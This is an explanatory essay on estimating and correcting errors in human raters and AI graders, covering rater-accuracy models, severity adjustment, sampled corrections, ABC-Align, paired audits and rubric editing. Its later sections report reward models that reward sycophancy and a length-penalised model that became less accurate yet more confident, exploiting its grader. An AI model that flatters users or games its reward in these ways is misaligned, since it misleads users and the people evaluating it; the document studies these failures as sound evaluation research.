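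Outcomes can also expose mistakes. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A judge who detains low-risk defendants may have misjudged the risk, or may have unusual preferences or private information. Rambachan shows that, without further assumptions, some combination of preferences and information can justify any pattern of decisions.

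Rambachan assumed that certain facts, such as a defendant's history of missing court, affect a judge's decision only through the predicted risk. Because the courts assigned judges roughly at random, Rambachan could also calculate limits on how often detained defendants would have missed court if released. Some judges released groups of people who missed court more often than the detained defendants could have. On this evidence, at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes.

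A chat service could use the same reasoning. Suppose raters pass 80% of long replies and 60% of short ones, but account records show that the promised refund arrived equally often after both. The raters overrate long replies if length matters only as a sign that a reply is correct, but they may be right if customers value a full explanation for its own sake. The records don't show which is the case, so the service has to decide.

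Researchers also have no tools yet for telling how far a particular rating reflects a stable preference, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy

When several people rate the same chats, a statistical model can estimate how often each of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It gives each chat an unknown true label and each rater a table of error rates, such as how often that rater passes a bad chat. It then alternates between two steps, usually starting from the majority vote:

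1. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their ratings with the current labels.
2. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

A simplified example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Ana, Ben and Chloe pass or fail the same chats, and each is equally accurate on good and bad ones. Ana agrees with Ben on 66% of chats and with Chloe on 66%, while Ben and Chloe agree on 58%. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which leads to

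2 × agreement − 1 = (2 × one rater's accuracy − 1) × (2 × the other's accuracy − 1)

Ana agrees with Ben and Chloe equally often, so their accuracies must be equal. For Ben and Chloe, the left side is 0.16, so each factor is 0.4 and each of them is right 70% of the time. For Ana and Ben, the left side is 0.32, so Ana's factor is 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time.

These estimates can overturn a majority vote. Suppose half of all chats are good, and Ana fails a chat that Ben and Chloe pass. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081 if the chat is bad and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049 if it is good. The probability that the chat is bad is therefore 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or 62%.

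The agreement figures fit equally well if Ana is right 10% of the time and the others are right 30% of the time, because both factors can be negative. This is another case of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, and the same mild assumption rules it out.

The method also fails when raters don't make their mistakes independently. Suppose 20% of chats contain a fluent wrong answer that all three raters pass, while they rate the other 80% as before. Their pairwise agreement rises to 73%, 73% and 66%. The same calculation now estimates Ben's and Chloe's accuracy at 79% each, although it has fallen to 56%. It still estimates Ana's at 90%, although hers has fallen to 72%. The method would also give too little weight to a careful fourth rater who failed those chats.

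Measuring disagreement within a panel can't reveal a mistake that every member makes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that such a measure is zero for every unanimous vote, whether the vote is right or wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this problem in language models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the models' errors were so strongly correlated that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with similar error rates. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most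 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers. Language models have more in common than most groups of people do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) lists shared training data, model families and later training as likely reasons for their shared errors.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out what a panel's votes show if its errors may be related in any way. By themselves, the votes are compatible with any true share of good chats from 0% to 100%. Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. If a grader passes at least a share a of good chats and fails at least a share b of bad ones, and it passes a share w of all chats, then

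(w + b − 1) / b ≤ true share of good chats ≤ w / a

If a grader passes 82% of chats, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the true share lies between 78% and 91%. Finding a and b requires some chats with known correct labels.

### Adjusting for severity

Differences in severity distort comparisons when raters score different chats. Many-facet Rasch measurement estimates each rater's severity together with the quality of each item. John Linacre developed it in the 1980s from the test-scoring model of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For a pass or fail, the model is

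ln(P / (1 − P)) = quality − severity

where P is the chance that the rater passes the item. Versions for longer scales also subtract the difficulty of the criterion and of reaching each level.

Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same set of similar chats, and Ana passes 80% while Ben passes 50%. Their log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so Ben is more severe by 1.39. Ben then rates a set of Welsh chats alone and passes 40%, a log-odds of −0.41. On Ana's scale, that becomes −0.41 + 1.39 = 0.98, or 73%. Comparing Ana's 80% directly with Ben's 40% would have made the Welsh service look much worse, even though most of the gap came from Ben's severity.

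The adjustment depends on overlap between raters. If Ana had rated only English chats and Ben only Welsh ones, with no chats or colleagues in common, it would be impossible to tell whether low Welsh scores came from Ben's strictness or from poor service.

The model also measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters. Analysts usually set the average severity to zero, so if every rater is one point too generous, the model attributes the extra point to the chats. An added term can show that Ben favours long replies more than Ana does, but if both favour them equally, the model counts the preference as quality. Shifting the grader's scores to match the raters' average also leaves these shared errors in place.

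Both models require data on who gave each rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public preference data does not reliably include rater IDs and usually lacks details such as workload and breaks. A service that hires its own raters can record all of this from the start.

### Correcting a total with a checked sample

If a service only needs an overall figure, it can measure the grader's average error on a random sample and subtract it. Suppose the grader passes 82% of all chats. On a random sample it passes 81%, while people pass 76% of the same chats. The grader's pass rate is five points too high, so the corrected figure is 82 − 5 = 77%.

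Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. As Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *ABC-Align*, the general form is

estimate = H + λ(U − A)

H is the human raters' result on the sample, A is the grader's result on the same sample, and U is the grader's result on the chats nobody rated. In a large service, U is almost the same as the grader's result for all chats. With λ = 1, the estimate is 76 + (82 − 81) = 77.

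The people's 76% is already a fair estimate, so the reason to add the grader is to make it more precise. Suppose the sample has 1,000 chats and the grader disagrees with people on 9% of them, passing 7% that people fail and failing 2% that people pass. The people's figure alone has a 95% margin of error of 2.6 points, and the corrected figure has a margin of 1.8. Without the grader, the service would need about 2,100 human ratings to get the same margin. If the grader and people disagreed on 30% of chats, the corrected figure's margin would be 3.4 points, wider than without the grader. A smaller λ protects against this by giving the grader less influence, and at λ = 0 the grader has none.

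The sample has to be random, like the answers that Texas sends for human scoring to check its engine, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't be used. The correction applies only to the total. It shows that the grader passed too many chats but not which ones, and an overall error of five points could be fifteen points among Welsh chats. To correct the Welsh figure, the service needs a sample of Welsh chats.

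The 77% estimates the share of chats the raters would have passed. If they believe the assistant's false refund dates, the corrected figure still counts chats with those mistakes as passes. Suppose experts check the same 1,000 chats against the refund policy and customers' accounts, and pass only 70%. The estimate becomes 82 + (70 − 81) = 71%. Experts are expensive, but this method has them read only 1,000 chats instead of a million.

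### Carrying the correction into training

Frankel and colleagues use a similar correction to train reward models when human ratings are scarce and automatic labels are plentiful. At each step, training follows a gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that would best reduce the loss. H, A and U now stand for gradients instead of pass rates, and their method, ABC-Align, combines them as

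update = A + a(H − A) + b(U − A)

When a = 1, this is prediction-powered inference. On average the update then matches human ratings, but it is noisy because H comes from few examples. A smaller a reduces the noise and lets through a share, 1 − a, of the automatic labels' bias. With plentiful automatic labels, the best compromise is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the bias, S is the variation in the human gradient that the automatic labels can't predict, and n is the number of human ratings used at each step. If B² = 0.01 and S = 1, the best a is 0.2 with 25 ratings and 0.8 with 400. So the method gives human ratings more weight when there are more of them or when the automatic labels are more biased. B and S aren't known in advance, so the method adjusts a and b during training.

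In one test, Frankel and colleagues kept human preferences for 5% of a dataset and had a smaller reward model label the rest. The smaller model agreed with people 74% of the time, and its disagreements were concentrated on features such as wordiness and formatting. ABC-Align reached 78% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 71% for an earlier prediction-powered method, 68% for pooling all the labels, and 66% for using the human labels alone.

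ABC-Align did five points better than the human labels alone, even when the automatic labels agreed with people only half the time, which is no better than guessing. Such labels shouldn't contain useful information about preferences, so part of the method's advantage may come from something else, such as steadier training.

ABC-Align can reduce an automatic labeller's errors, but it defines accuracy as agreement with human preferences, so it can't remove a mistake that the raters share.

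### Paired items

An audit with paired items tests for a particular bias. The service makes two versions of a chat that differ only in a feature that shouldn't affect the score, and has the grader score both. Any consistent difference in scores must come from that feature.

Pairing also makes small biases easier to detect. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 across chats, and the difference between two versions of the same chat has a standard deviation of 0.5. With two versions of each of 200 chats, the average difference has a margin of error of 0.07 points. Comparing 200 long chats with 200 unrelated short ones would give a margin of 0.2.

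Changing only one feature can be difficult. Padding a reply to make it longer may also make it more repetitive. Software that rewrites a message in another dialect can produce awkward phrases, as it may have done in Mire and colleagues' test. The user's opinion is easier to change on its own. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had language models rate poems, mathematical solutions and arguments after the user said they liked or disliked the text. Since the text was identical, any average difference in the ratings was a response to the user's opinion. To test for gender bias, they changed only the names and pronouns in requests for job recommendations.

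To find out where a bias came from, the service can show its raters the same pairs, with each rater seeing only one randomly chosen version from each pair. If raters also score the padded replies higher, the grader probably learned the preference from them. If they don't, the base model or the fitting is a more likely source, and hiring better raters won't help.

The service can then add pairs to the training data, giving both versions the same score. Testing the grader on new pairs, with different kinds of padding or different opinions, would show whether it had stopped responding to the feature in general. An audit will still miss any bias that nobody thought to test for.

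### Editing the criteria

If a grader uses written criteria, people can see some of its errors in the weight given to each criterion. Gaebler and colleagues turned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave, into 329 criteria. Three language models following the constitution ranked possible replies, and the researchers fitted weights for 89 of the criteria to those rankings. Because the rankings came from models, the study shows how to correct AI judges and is only indirect evidence about human raters.

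The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weights fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings rewarded it. The sycophancy weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers could see the weight that rewarded sycophancy, so they replaced it with a penalty. They then scored a fixed set of possible replies with the edited weights and trained each model on the highest-scoring ones. With stronger penalties, all three models responded much less to whether the user liked the text, including for arguments, which the researchers had left out of the training data.

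Some of the response remained, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic reply the lower sycophancy score. A large penalty doesn't help in those cases.

Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not have positive weights and desirable behaviours could not have negative ones, and the results were similar. Such a constraint stops the grader from rewarding sycophancy directly, but it may give sycophancy a weight of zero instead of penalising it. If sycophantic replies are also warmer, a positive weight on warmth can still favour them.

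A rubric can also block a bias by having no criterion that expresses it. In another experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the models trained with them, while rubric-based ones passed on little, even without constraints on the weights. The rubric had a criterion for treating people differently because of gender, but none recorded which gender benefited, so the weights could not directly favour the stereotype.

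### When a correction moves the problem

Removing one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a reward model and subtracted points for each token (a word or part of a word) in a reply. At the strongest penalty, the average reply shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The same training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages the model from expressing doubt, because caveats make replies longer.

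Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice questions would have counted the correction as a success.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can rule out this kind of failure, even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply. They construct four cases in which a corrected reward model gets identical test results. A model trained against it improves in two of the cases, though in one of them it also picks up more of another unwanted feature, and doesn't improve in the other two. The cases differ only in the starting model, which determines which replies training can make more common. A test set with no short, overconfident replies can't show whether the reward model overrates them.

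Published corrections have the same problem. When Lamparth and colleagues retested one method on five reward models, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all replies. But among replies to the same prompt, four models now favoured shorter replies, and in three this new bias was stronger than the old one. None of the 30 published works the researchers reviewed reported enough evidence to show that its correction worked without causing a different problem.

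They recommend training at least two different models against the corrected grader, or using the grader to choose among those models' replies. The developer should then measure real quality and track other features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. This can show that the problem hasn't moved to one of the tracked features, but it could still have moved to one that isn't tracked.

These results are compatible with the more encouraging ones from Gaebler and colleagues, who found that changing one weight left other measured behaviours mostly unchanged. Their models learned from the best of a fixed set of replies, so they had less opportunity to exploit the grader than a model that keeps writing new replies during reinforcement learning. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether their corrections would still work under reinforcement learning.

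### Choosing a remedy

The remedies need different things and miss different errors:

| Remedy | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Better rater training | A correct standard to teach, and time to apply it | Mistakes in the training itself |
| Dawid and Skene's method | Several ratings of each chat, and rater IDs | Errors that raters share |
| Many-facet Rasch measurement | Raters linked by chats or colleagues in common | Errors that raters share |
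| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample rated by well-informed people | Which individual chats have the wrong score |
| Paired items | A feature that shouldn't affect the score | Features nobody tests |
| Editing criteria | A criterion that describes the error | Errors that no criterion covers |
| Appeals | People who notice a wrong score and complain | Scores that are wrong in someone's favour |

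Better rater training prevents errors instead of correcting them later. For the refund chats, giving raters the policy and a few more minutes might reduce errors more than any statistical model. But training also makes raters more alike. If the instructor wrongly says that store credit counts as a refund, 20 raters who once disagreed will all make the same mistake, and their agreement will rise. The service should therefore judge the training by whether raters give the right scores on chats with known answers.

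Appeals can uncover errors that nobody thought to look for, because the people affected know things that the raters and the grader don't, such as whether a customer's refund arrived. But customers who still believe a false promise have no reason to complain. Scores that are too high may also go unchallenged, as Texas schools asked for a second reading when scores looked too low.

One-sided appeals also create an offset. Suppose 10% of exam scores are one point too low and another 10% are one point too high, so the average is right. If appeals correct half of the low scores and none of the high ones, the average ends up 0.05 points too high. An exam board can avoid this by rereading a random sample of the exams that nobody appealed.
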